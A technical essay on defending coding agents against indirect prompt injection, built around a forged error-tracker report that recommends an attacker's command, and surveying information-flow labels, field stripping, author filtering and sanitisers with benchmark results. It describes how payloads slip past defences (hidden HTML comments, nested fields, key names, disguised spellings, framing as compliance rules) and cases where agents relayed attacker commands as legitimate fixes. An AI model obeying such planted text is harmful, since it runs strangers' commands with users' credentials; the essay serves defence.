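In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL guards against a weakness in the two-model design he proposed in 2023, where forged values can pass from one model to the other. If a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, an attacker who can write to the notes can make the second model extract a different address.

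CaMeL's interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes and applies that label to every value derived from it. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the email or asks the user.

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival defence, reports a test of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. In that test, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let through four attacks. Ma and colleagues, who tuned attacks against ten defences, likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

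Missing documentation may account for some of this loss. The main model has to write code that parses a tool's results before it has seen any, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's return format to complete a reasonable share of tasks. The paper describes writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job. A harder problem for the shop is that debugging rarely follows a program written in advance, because what a developer does after the first failed test depends on how it failed.

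CaMeL uses fewer tokens than FIDES, though. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In that setting, CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens and FIDES added 29.6 times. FIDES calls the main model again at every step with the whole history, whereas CaMeL calls it once.

### The Agent Framework release

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft describes the feature as experimental and asks developers for comments on its defaults. The document gives no attack or completion rates for the released code, so the research results are only a rough guide to how that code performs.

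A developer using the software labels the data sources and marks each sensitive tool. One setting blocks a tool while the context is untrusted, and another limits how confidential the context can be when the tool runs. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorting GitHub issues encounters a planted instruction to read a file of secrets and publish the contents as a comment. The software lets the agent read the file and labels the contents private. It then blocks the comment, because the comment tool accepts only public data.

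By default the software also hides untrusted results behind variables. Microsoft's documentation says that every answer from the second model is labelled untrusted and describes no exception for yes-or-no answers, so the release seems stricter here than the research system. It also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. This may be the most useful feature for a team like the shop's, because a week's trial would show how often the policy would interfere with ordinary work before the team turned on blocking.

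### A source with the wrong label

Costa and colleagues assume that the labels are right, and the rest of their defence depends on this. The shop pays for its error tracker and the agent logs in with the company's account, so a developer could easily label the tracker as an internal service. Microsoft's documentation gives an internal database as an example of trusted data, although many internal databases contain text that customers typed. If the tracker is labelled as trusted, the context window stays trusted at step 3 and the host runs the attacker's command at step 5 without warning.

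A forgotten label could have the same effect. Microsoft's announcement says the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted, but the documentation says it treats the tool's output as untrusted by default. Operators should test which default their installed version uses.

Labelling field by field is more precise but leaves more room for error. The tracker's own count of 3 in the forged record looks trustworthy, but the attacker could have controlled that number. A similar problem appeared in the tests of FIDES, when the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged a large payment suspicious from its amount, which had a trusted label, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. The policy allowed this, even though a stranger who sends the user money also chooses the amount.

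Labels can get lost in saved files as well as in summaries, for instance if another agent later treats this agent's notes on SHOP-4127 as the team's own work. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that software should track the influence of untrusted data through paraphrase, decisions and stored memories as well as direct copying. In 400 test scenarios, their system traced untrusted data to sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES did. The system works offline, so it can reveal a missing label but not in time to block the call.

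### Harm within the permitted actions

Labels restrict which actions untrusted data may influence, but an attacker can still steer the choice among those actions. Suppose the shop's agent asks the second model whether the error calls for editing the file or returning to the previous release, which has a known security hole. The forged message only has to make "previous release" the more likely answer, which is a single bit in a form the policy accepts.

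Researchers who study computer-use agents call this branch steering. The attacker gets the agent to take a dangerous path already in its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, which fixes in advance the web requests and MCP calls that each branch may make. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across four benchmarks. Such limits would help the shop only if somebody had thought to forbid the old release.

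The proof behind FIDES covers explicit flows, in which software copies data from one place to another, but not implicit flows, in which data determines what the agent does next. Costa and colleagues considered covering both but decided that doing so would forbid too many ordinary calls. When Choi and colleagues attacked CaMeL with forged data, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded under its normal policies and none succeeded in its strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows.

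Some of the permitted attacks in AgentDojo look harmless, such as adding an event with no guests to the user's calendar. Another makes the agent recommend a particular hotel. Costa and colleagues did not count these as successful injections because they broke no policy, but a user who books the hotel might consider that attack successful.

A policy for the command line also has to check the arguments. In the FIDES tests, the rule for consequential tools checked only the label of the context. If a developer told the agent to apply the fix suggested in the report, the main model could pass the hidden text to the command line without reading it. The context would still be trusted, so the rule would allow the command even if it could do serious damage.

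### A user who approves the exception

Both FIDES and CaMeL can ask the user to allow a call that breaks the policy. The shop's developer would then see a request to run a command in an untrusted context. Because of over-tainting, most such requests would be for harmless commands, such as running the tests, and a developer who has approved twenty may not look closely at the next.

Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that need approval for every consequential call with agents that need it only when a call breaks the policy. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the first kind needed 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

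They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to labels, because it gives the unprotected agent credit for tasks that a careful operator would have required it to get approval for. When nobody was available to approve actions, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, tells the main model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, and it completed 59.1%. The argument is fair for operators who review each action, but many developers don't, and for them the table above better shows what they would give up.

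Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes the data's label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This would be dangerous with the forged error report, because the developer would skim a believable message and, with one click, let the whole record direct the agent's commands.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject malicious calls, so they measure how often an agent interrupts its user, not how well the user decides. The GitHub demonstration by Choi and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption, because the agents presented the attacker's command as a maintainer's fix. In a second attack, Choi and colleagues planted a fake review result in a proposed code change, and the agents' requests for permission to merge it were just as misleading.

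The host could write the request from its own labels, which the attacker can't alter. For example, the host might tell the developer that the command follows from text any visitor to the website could have submitted. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the origin of data in this way but leave the design to future work. Until someone has tested such a screen, the shop could use the Agent Framework setting that blocks violations without an option to approve them. The developer would then have to run some of the tests by hand.

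## Removing free-text fields from tool output

The forged error report is dangerous only if the model reads the advice in it. Stripping removes whole free-text fields from tool output before the output enters the context window, so the model never sees that advice. A date or a count of 3 can't hold an instruction, so an agent that receives only such values has no injected instructions to follow. FIDES also withholds text, but it stores the text in a variable that the agent can open later, whereas stripping doesn't keep a copy for the agent to open.

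A stripping filter removes free-text fields regardless of their content, so rewording a payload won't get it through. It removes genuine error messages along with forged ones, so the agent may lose information it needs.

### From inventory to allowlist

An operator can decide what to strip from a tool's output as follows:

1. List every field the tool can return, including fields inside other fields.
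2. Note who can write to each one.
3. Decide whether the agent's task needs it.
4. Put the needed fields on an allowlist.
5. Give each listed field a type too narrow for prose, such as a number within a range, a date, a choice from a fixed list, or an identifier with a limited length and alphabet.
6. Drop every other field, and any listed field whose value doesn't fit its type.
7. Log each removal.

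A tool's output can contain more free-text fields than expected. Sentry's library for the Elixir programming language defines an error event with 27 fields, 24 of which belong to the service's general format. Of those 24, only the identifier, timestamp, level and platform have types too narrow for prose. The level is one of five words, from "debug" to "fatal", and Sentry specifies an identifier of 32 lowercase hexadecimal characters. The other 20 fields are strings or structures that can contain strings.

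These types describe what the library sends. An attacker can submit a report without the library and try to put anything in any field, so the filter has to check every value itself. For the same reason, the operator should note who could write to a field, not who normally does.

Type coercion converts a value to the required type and passes on the result instead of the original. Some parsers, such as JavaScript's `parseInt`, read the number at the start of a string and ignore any text after it. A filter that passes on the number drops that text, but one that only checks that the conversion worked and then passes on the original string lets the text through.

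Identifiers need the most care. A file path of 80 letters and slashes has room for a short instruction, unlike a string of twelve digits and dots. The filter can check the path against a list of files in the project, so that the agent receives only names the shop's own developers chose.

### The forged record before and after

For the shop's forged record, the rules might look like this:

| Field | Who can set it | Rule | What the agent receives |
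|---|---|---|---|
| id | The tracker | "SHOP-" and up to six digits | SHOP-4127 |
| timestamp | Anyone with the public key | Convert to a date and print in one format | 2026-09-14T08:32:10Z |
| level | Anyone with the key | One of five words | error |
| count | The tracker, by counting reports that anyone can send | Whole number up to 1,000,000 | 3 |
| file path | Anyone with the key | Must match a file in the shop's repository | src/checkout/cart.js |
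| release | Anyone with the key | Must match one of the shop's releases | 4.18.2 |
| message | Anyone with the key | Drop | Nothing |
| context keys | Anyone with the key | Drop names and values | Nothing |

The stripped output shows that something failed three times in `cart.js` in the current release. The attacker can still send the agent to the wrong file or make a trivial error look urgent, but can no longer recommend a command.

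The filter should also tell the agent, in a fixed sentence, that it removed some fields. Otherwise the model may conclude that the error had no message. The log entry needs similar care, because an agent that later reads the log would encounter any payload copied into it. The filter can record sizes instead:

```
SHOP-4127  removed: message (412 characters), contexts (3 keys, 188 characters)
```

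An investigator who needs the text can still find it in the tracker.

### Fields to keep or fields to remove

A list of fields to remove is quicker to write than an allowlist, but it can leave untrusted text in the output. If an operator lists only `message` for a Sentry event, 23 other fields remain. One of them, `exception`, often repeats the same text, because it includes the error message when a program reports an exception (an error that interrupts its normal execution).

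A list of fields to remove also goes out of date. If the vendor adds a "suggested cause" field, the filter will pass it to the agent before anyone has reviewed it. An allowlist blocks the new field, and the agent may do slightly worse until somebody adds it to the list. The removal log makes the omission easy to notice, and missing data is a much smaller problem than a stolen cloud key.

An operator can also remove whole tools. GitHub (2025) lets users of its MCP server load only the tools they name, so an agent that needs to read files need not load the tools that return strangers' comments. GitHub promotes this mainly as a way to save space. It found that loading three to ten commonly used tools used about 60% to 90% less of the context window than loading the default set.

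### Text that filters miss

Some filters check every value in a record but copy the key names unchanged, and would have missed part of the payload in the Sentry case. Sentry allows any name for a context and any key inside it except `type`. A safer filter starts with an empty record and fills it using key names from its own code, so no key name from the incoming data can get through.

Nested data causes a similar problem, because a filter that checks only the top level of a record will miss a paragraph three levels down. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, which documents the security company's MCP server, describes a cleaner that works through nested objects and lists down to a depth limit. A filter with such a limit should drop everything below it, because otherwise an attacker can just place the payload deeper. For stripping, it's simpler to drop any object or list unless the allowlist names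 the individual fields inside it.

Error messages are easy to overlook because they don't follow a tool's usual format. When a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool fails, it returns a text block with the flag `isError`, and the MCP specification recommends passing this text to the model so that it can correct its call. If the error quotes a value that a stranger supplied, the stranger's words reach the model. The filter can replace the text with a fixed sentence for each kind of failure, but the agent then loses useful detail. For instance, the error in the specification's example includes the current date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future.

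Anyone who can upload a file can make its name a whole sentence, even though file names look like identifiers. MCP tools can return links to files, each with a name, an address and sometimes a description. They can also return images and audio, which may contain written or spoken instructions that a check on text fields would miss. The operator therefore needs an allowlist for content types as well as one for fields.

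### The same data twice

Under the July 2026 specification, an MCP result can contain two copies of its data. The `content` field holds a list of items such as text and images, while `structuredContent` holds a JSON value that software can process directly. For compatibility with older clients, the specification recommends that a tool returning structured content also return the same JSON as text. A filter that stripped only the structured copy would produce something like this:

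```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"id\": \"SHOP-4127\", \"message\": \"… [forged advice]\", …}"
    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "id": "SHOP-4127", "level": "error", "count": 3 },
  "isError": false
}
```

Stripping the structured data has no effect if the client gives the model the original text block. The filter should discard that block and write a new one from the stripped data. Comparing the two copies wouldn't work reliably, because the text doesn't have to be JSON. One of the specification's examples pairs a structured list of two users with an English sentence about them.

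A tool can also declare an output schema, a formal description of the fields and types in its structured results. The server must then return results that fit the schema, and the specification recommends that clients check them. Many schemas are still too loose to block free text. In the specification's weather example, temperature and humidity are numbers, but `conditions` is a string with no limit on its length or wording, so a page of instructions would pass the check. The operator needs a stricter schema, with ranges, fixed choices and a ban on unlisted fields.

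### Where to run the filter

The filter can run in the MCP server, in a gateway between the servers and the clients, or in the client. The server has the best data for filtering because it receives separate fields from the service behind it, often with the author's identity. But it has no information about the agent's task, and an operator who uses a vendor's hosted server can't change its code.

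Once a server has merged the fields into prose, later filters can't easily separate them. Glama's *adding tools*, a copy of Sentry's developer instructions for its MCP server, has each tool build a single string of formatted text. The string ends with a section on how to use the information, including which tool to call next. A gateway that receives it would have to guess where the stranger's error message ends. The template may also help explain why Tenet's forgery was convincing, since genuine results include advice on what to do next.

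The output of GitHub's server is easier to filter. In a developer's test for Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), the server returned a whole issue as JSON inside one text block. A gateway can parse that text, remove fields and write it out again.

A gateway can apply one policy to all of an organisation's MCP servers if clients can reach them only through the gateway. Data that the agent fetches in other ways bypasses it. For example, an agent with a command line can read the same issue with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. GitHub's *gh aw mcpg* describes a separate proxy mode that intercepts requests from `gh` and recognises about 25 URL patterns as well as GitHub's query language. Each new route to the data needs similar work.

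Some clients let an operator install a hook, a script that the client runs at a set point, such as after each tool call. Depending on the client, a hook can cover command output and local files as well as MCP results, and it may be able to use the developer's request to decide which fields the task needs. It has the same difficulty with prose as a gateway, and someone has to install it on every developer's machine. A hook can strip fields only if the client lets it replace a result before the model reads it, so the operator should check that the client allows this.

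The shop would probably do best to write its own small MCP server that requests records from the tracker's web interface and returns only the six permitted fields. The agent would then not need the vendor's server. The shop would also have to keep the tracker's access token out of the agent's reach, or the agent could request the full record from the command line.

### Filtering by author

A filter can also remove text based on who wrote it. GitHub's MCP server has offered this as "lockdown mode" since December 2025. In a public repository, the server returns text only from people with push access (permission to change the repository's code). It returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request (a proposed code change) written by an outsider, and it leaves out outsiders' comments and reviews. The mode doesn't affect private repositories.

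Classmethod's test in August 2026 showed that lockdown mode depends on the agent's own permissions. The server blocked an issue by an outsider, as intended, but it also blocked one by an apparent maintainer. According to both error messages, the access token wasn't allowed to look up the author's permissions. The test therefore shows that the mode blocks content when it can't check the author, which is the safer way to fail, but not that it can tell authors apart. Both messages also contained the author's username, so a short string chosen by an outsider still got through.

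GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically in a repository, used to have a similar switch. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), a setting with several levels replaced it in March. The documentation from GitHub ranks content roughly as follows:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
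| unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | Everything else, including content from users with no connection to the project |

The operator chooses a minimum level, and a gateway removes everything below it before the model reads the result. The default for public repositories is "approved". The gateway logs each removed item's author, the tool that returned it and the reason for removing it, so a maintainer can check whether the minimum is too strict.

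*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, filters content by author rather than relying on detecting suspicious text. Attackers learn to rephrase payloads or split them across fields, and maintainers have to keep deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Filtering by author avoids these problems, but GitHub Next acknowledges that it fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account.

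Maintainers can let an outsider's issue through by adding a label to it. An optional feature also lets them approve an issue with a thumbs-up or heart reaction, which seems risky because people often use these just to thank someone. Either approval should apply only to the text the maintainer read, because the author could otherwise add a payload by editing the issue afterwards.

Treating everything in a private repository as approved is also questionable. If the shop used software that copied customers' emails or error reports into one, text written by strangers would count as approved.

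Some tasks can't use author-based filtering because they need text from everyone. GitHub's older documentation for lockdown mode lists several, including sorting new issues and detecting spam. Author-based filtering also suits error trackers poorly, because error reports have no verified author. The shop could get part of the benefit by sending errors from its own servers to a separate project, with a key that never appears in a web page, and letting the agent read messages only from that project. Those messages would still need checking, since server errors often quote what a visitor typed into a form.

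### A reader that returns only typed values

If the agent needs some of the information in the message, a reader agent without tools can extract it, as in FIDES. Here, though, the reader fills in a form that the operator has fixed in advance. Software checks the form and passes the values to an acting agent, which has the tools but never receives the message. A fixed form is easier to build and test than questions that the main model chooses as it works, but it is less flexible.

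The shop's form could have three fields:

```
error type:  one of 10 choices (missing value, wrong type, timeout, …)
file:        one of the project's 200 source files
line:        a whole number from 1 to the length of the file
```

If every file has 500 lines, there are 10 × 200 × 500 = 1,000,000 ways to fill in the form, so it can carry log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. English text takes eight bits per character, so that is about as much information as two or three letters. Even if the forged advice completely takes over the reader, the acting agent receives only an error type, a file and a line number.

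This guarantee holds only if ordinary software checks the form. If another language model did the checking, the attacker could try to manipulate that model too.

The form also doesn't ensure that the values are true. The attacker could waste the acting agent's time by sending it to the wrong line. A field for "package to install" would be far worse, because the attacker's package has a valid name. The operator should include a field only if every value it permits would be safe coming from an attacker.

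GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* applies a related restriction to what an agent sends out. The agent can read from GitHub but not write to it. To change anything, it submits a request of a defined type, such as creating an issue or adding a comment, and the gateway records the request. A hijacked agent can't invent a new type of operation, though it could still put the attacker's words in a comment.

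### A test of tool-result parsing

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tests a version of this idea in which a model designs a new form for every tool call. Before the call, the model states which data it expects, in what format and within what limits. After the tool returns its result, the model follows a second prompt to extract only those values, and the agent receives them in place of the original result. Yu and colleagues call this step ParseData.

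ParseData does little when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added CheckTool, which gives the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, CheckTool uses another prompt to instruct the model to delete the words that triggered the call.

Both steps were tested on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with three open-weight models and three standard attacks. The table gives percentages for the strongest attack, in which the payload is written to look like an important message from the user.

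| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.86 | 56.27 | 26.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | ParseData | 54.64 | 54.27 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.45 | 52.37 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.48 | 35.09 | 22.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ParseData | 38.14 | 33.40 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.87 | 26.03 | 0.00 |
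| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.51 | 65.96 | 29.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | ParseData | 63.92 | 58.80 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.36 | 47.42 | 0.11 |

The two steps together stopped nearly every attack, but they also kept models from completing many tasks. Yu and colleagues describe task completion under attack as competitive, which is fair for gpt-oss-120b but not for Qwen3 32B. Most tool results contain no attack, so task completion without an attack should matter more to operators, and there Qwen3 32B fell from 84% to 45%.

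Part of that loss came from CheckTool, which sometimes mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. With ParseData alone, Qwen3 32B did better when the extraction prompt also included the whole conversation. It completed 72% of tasks when not under attack, and the strongest attack succeeded 1.2% of the time. A simpler defence, which selects the necessary tools in advance and withholds the others, also completed 72% of tasks but let 7.9% of attacks succeed. Adding the conversation hurt Llama 3.1 70B, reducing the tasks it completed from 38% to 26%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning, so newer models may lose less.

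The method gives weaker protection than a filter written in ordinary code because the model that extracts the values has to read the payload, and the format is only a request in its prompt. The requested format may also be a plain string, which can hold anything. None of the three attacks targeted the extraction step, so the low success rates don't show how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that false data in the right format would pass, such as an attacker's email address in place of the real recipient's.

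### When the task needs the message

Without the message, the shop's agent knows that `cart.js` fails but not how. The agent might well notice in a 60-line file that the code reads the first item without checking whether the cart is empty, but it probably wouldn't in a 2,000-line file. The shop could estimate how much the missing messages hinder the agent by giving it the stripped records and old code for fifty errors that developers have already fixed, then counting how many the agent fixes.

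The filter can restore some of the lost information in a safer form. A line number helps a lot, and the filter can check it against the length of the file. Sentry's Elixir library also lets a program send its message as a template with placeholders, and list the details separately. A filter could search the shop's source code for the template, pass it on only if it matches exactly, and drop the details. An attacker could still choose which template to send, but the shop's developers would have written the words. This wouldn't cover the empty cart, where the message comes from the visitor's browser, unless the shop also listed the standard messages browsers produce.

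For the remaining cases, the host can load the full text into a separate session. The main agent works from the stripped record and, if it gets stuck, asks for an explanation of SHOP-4127. The host then starts a session that has the message and a read-only copy of the code, but no command line, network access or credentials. If the model in this session follows the forged advice, the worst it can do is write a misleading explanation.

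That explanation can't go straight back to the main agent, because it might repeat the forged advice, much as Sentry's agent Seer passed on a forged fix. The session could return a typed form instead, or the developer could read the explanation and describe the fault to the main agent in their own words. Even with its command line removed, the session should propose file changes for review rather than save them, because they could affect test scripts and build settings that the developer's machine will run later.

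The developer could also believe the explanation and run the attacker's command by hand. A person may be more likely than an agent to wonder why a recommendation for an unfamiliar package appears in an error tracker, especially if the host shows where the original message came from.

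## Cleaning text that has to stay

When an agent can't do without a stranger's text, the operator can sanitise it instead of stripping it. Sanitising keeps the text field but removes or alters the parts that may carry instructions. An ideal sanitiser would do this to the message in the shop's forged record:

```
before:  Cannot read the first item of an empty cart. [forged advice from the tracker]
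after:   Cannot read the first item of an empty cart.
```

A sanitiser keeps the field that a stripping filter would remove, so its protection depends on telling the forged advice from the error description. A detector has the same difficulty but classifies the text as a whole, so the host must either pass both the advice and the error or block both. When a sanitiser wrongly removes something, the agent usually loses a phrase rather than the whole record.

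The simplest sanitisers look only at characters and markup. Others compare the text with known attacks, search for instructions addressed to an AI system, or estimate whether a passage has changed what the agent is about to do.

### Invisible characters and markup

Normalisation uses fixed rules to convert text to a plain, standard form. Zscaler's MCP server normalises every string its tools return, in three stages:

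1. It deletes characters that are invisible or that change the direction of the text, such as zero-width spaces. Attackers can use these to make the text a person sees differ from the text the model reads.
2. It deletes every HTML tag and comment but keeps the text between the tags. It also reduces a Markdown image to its caption and rewrites a Markdown link as a caption followed by the address in parentheses.
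3. It checks the word after the opening marks of each Markdown code block, which normally names a programming language. If it finds a word such as "system" or "ignore" there, it writes "text" instead. The contents of the block stay as they were.

None of these stages checks what a sentence means. According to Zscaler's documentation, a plain sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions passes through unchanged. In the shop's record, the forged advice would lose any HTML and its links would look plainer, but the recommendation and the command would survive. The sentence in the third context key would also survive, because Zscaler's sanitiser was written for data with fixed key names and doesn't change them.

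Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters that the first stage deletes, and the second stage would remove the most useful word from a report about an unclosed `<div>`. For a coding agent, it would be better to delete only the comments and keep the tags as literal text.

Fixed rules give the same result every time, so developers can test them like any other code. Zscaler has 46 automated tests for its sanitiser.

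### Text that only the agent receives

Normalisation could have fixed a weakness in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that an attacker could hide a payload in an HTML comment. The website doesn't display these comments, so a human reviewer saw nothing unusual, but the service's programming interface returned the full text to coding agents. An agent that followed the payload could use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data. Spotlighting gave only partial protection because Microsoft's tools applied it inconsistently.

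Deleting HTML comments would force the attacker to write the payload in visible text, where a reviewer might notice it. This helps most when a person reads the text before the agent does, as in code review. It would do little for the shop, where the developer hands the agent a list of errors that nobody has opened.

### Pattern filters and classifiers

A pattern filter searches for fixed phrases, so rewording an attack defeats it, as with the filter Sentry added for Tenet's payload. A trained classifier is more flexible. It is a small model, trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, that scores each new text. The host blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

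Even a low false-positive rate adds up when an agent reads many tool outputs. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of harmless outputs and an agent reads forty of them during a task. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the task without a false alarm is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so more than half of harmless tasks would be interrupted.

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a recent classifier that stops the agent whenever it flags a tool output. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 69% to 7%. On SEP, a benchmark that hides an unrelated question or command in ordinary text, the same classifier only reduced the attack success rate from 68.3% to 67.5%. A different threshold wouldn't solve both problems, because raising it to spare harmless outputs would let even more attacks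 through.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar et al., 2026) tested two other classifiers with Gemini 3 Pro. When there was no attack, one classifier cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 93% to 59%. The other, PiGuard, which its developers designed specifically to reduce false alarms, cut it to 65%.

Security documents and bug reports are probably harder still. An advisory about prompt injection may quote a payload, and a good bug report often tells the reader which commands to run to reproduce the fault. Neither Das and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured false positives on such text, so an operator should run a classifier over a few hundred old records before letting it block anything. Even a correct detection can be unhelpful when a security team asks an agent to analyse an attack, because the agent needs to read the quoted payload.

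### CommandSans

CommandSans, a sanitiser by Das and colleagues, removes every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether malicious or harmless, on the principle that data shouldn't contain executable instructions. The sanitiser therefore doesn't have to judge intent, and nothing useful is lost if ordinary tool output doesn't need to contain such instructions.

A small language model labels each token 1 if it belongs to an instruction for an AI and 0 if it doesn't. Software deletes the tokens labelled 1 and passes the rest to the agent. The model can process only 512 tokens at a time, so it processes longer documents in overlapping windows.

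For training data, Das and colleagues took 2,000 samples from a public collection of tool calls and 2,000 from a collection of general requests to AI assistants, then had GPT-4 mark the instructions in them. They checked 100 samples from each run by hand and found that GPT-4 had mislabelled less than 5%. In one example, an email asks John to post an application and make a payment, then tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements, and only the request to the assistant is labelled.

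A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing injected instructions, and on text with random characters and HTML tags inserted. The table shows AgentDojo results, in percent, under the benchmark's standard attack.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 69.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans | 74.2 | 5.8 |
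| GPT-4o | CommandSans* | 77.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 88.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans* | 84.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 79.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans | 68.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans* | 74.2 | 0.8 |

The abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 is a little misleading about these numbers. It says that *CommandSans* reduces attack success 7- to 19-fold and needs no prompt injection examples for training. But the tool achieved that reduction only as CommandSans*, which was trained on such examples. The version trained without them cut attack success about four- to six-fold, which is still impressive. The abstract also reports no harm to the agent's usefulness, but with the plain version Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 66 of the 97 tasks instead of 77.

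It's also not clear how much of the gain comes from looking for instructions instead of attacks. Das and colleagues trained the same kind of model on nearly the same text, once with attack labels and once with instruction labels. On tool outputs from AgentDojo, the instruction labels raised the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.95. This score combines the share of instruction tokens a model finds with the share of its deletions that are correct. It barely changed on data from two other tests. The comparison also favours the instruction labels, because the GPT-4 procedure that produced them also produced the answer key.

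On BIPIA, another benchmark, CommandSans cut the overall attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%, but on questions about code the rate barely fell, from 35.5% to 35.0%. This should worry anyone who runs a coding agent, because the sanitiser removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code beside them. In the shop's record, it might likewise delete the words "run this command" and leave the command.

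Das and colleagues also invited expert attackers to defeat CommandSans on a simple email agent. The attackers had the source code, though not the trained model, and could see which parts of each email the sanitiser had removed. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without a defence. One successful email presented the attacker's goal as a compliance rule, and the others disguised the spelling of key words. CommandSans*, which Das and colleagues trained after the challenge, cut the rate to 1.7%, but nobody had designed an attack against it.

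### A ticket that says "restart the service"

Suppose a ticket in the shop's queue reads, "Checkout is timing out. Restart the service." Deleting the second sentence would be a mistake. If the developer has asked an agent to summarise the tickets, the agent needs that sentence as information, and if the developer has asked it to deal with the ticket, it needs the sentence to know what to do.

CommandSans should leave "Restart the service" in place, because a ticket normally addresses an engineer. The labelling prompt instructed GPT-4 not to mark sentences clearly meant for a person, and in one of its examples the items on a colleague's to-do list stay unmarked. However, the prompt also instructed GPT-4 to watch for short, bare commands, especially near the end of a text. "Restart the service" is a short, bare command, and the ticket doesn't specify who should carry it out, so the model could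 reasonably label it either way.

Leaving instructions to people in the text creates a more serious problem. Coding agents do work that developers used to do, so they often act on text written for developers. The forged advice in SHOP-4127 tells whoever is fixing the error to run a command, and it doesn't have to mention an AI. A sanitiser that worked as Das and colleagues intended could therefore leave the whole payload in place. According to *PARSE*, nobody appears to have tested this kind of labelling against payloads that imitate the document around them. *PARSE* also suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the model might make the opposite mistake and delete legitimate legal or financial wording such as "shall".

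Banning all instructions in data is therefore too strict for a sanitiser, just as it is for a prompt label. A sanitiser needs the user's request to treat the ticket correctly, and CommandSans doesn't receive it.

### Filters on both sides of a tool

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested filters that do receive the user's request. Each filter, which they call a firewall, is a language model with a prompt and no special training. The input filter removes confidential data from a tool call if the task doesn't require it. The output filter rewrites each tool result without the parts that look like planted instructions. The table gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, in percent.

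| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Input filter | 70.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Output filter | 74.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Both | 58.4 | 58.6 | 0.0 |

Adding the input filter to the output filter stopped no further attacks and lowered the task completion rate by about 16 percentage points. Like confidentiality labels, it wouldn't have protected the shop's cloud key, which never appears in a tool call.

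In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report perfect security on all four benchmarks they used. This is true for AgentDojo and for τ-bench, which simulates conversations with customers. It is nearly true for InjecAgent, where the output filter let through at most 0.3% of attacks. On Agent Security Bench, however, 16.3% of attacks succeeded, down from 68.8%. They attribute the remaining successes to attack tools that do harmless things, which the benchmark still counts as successful attacks.

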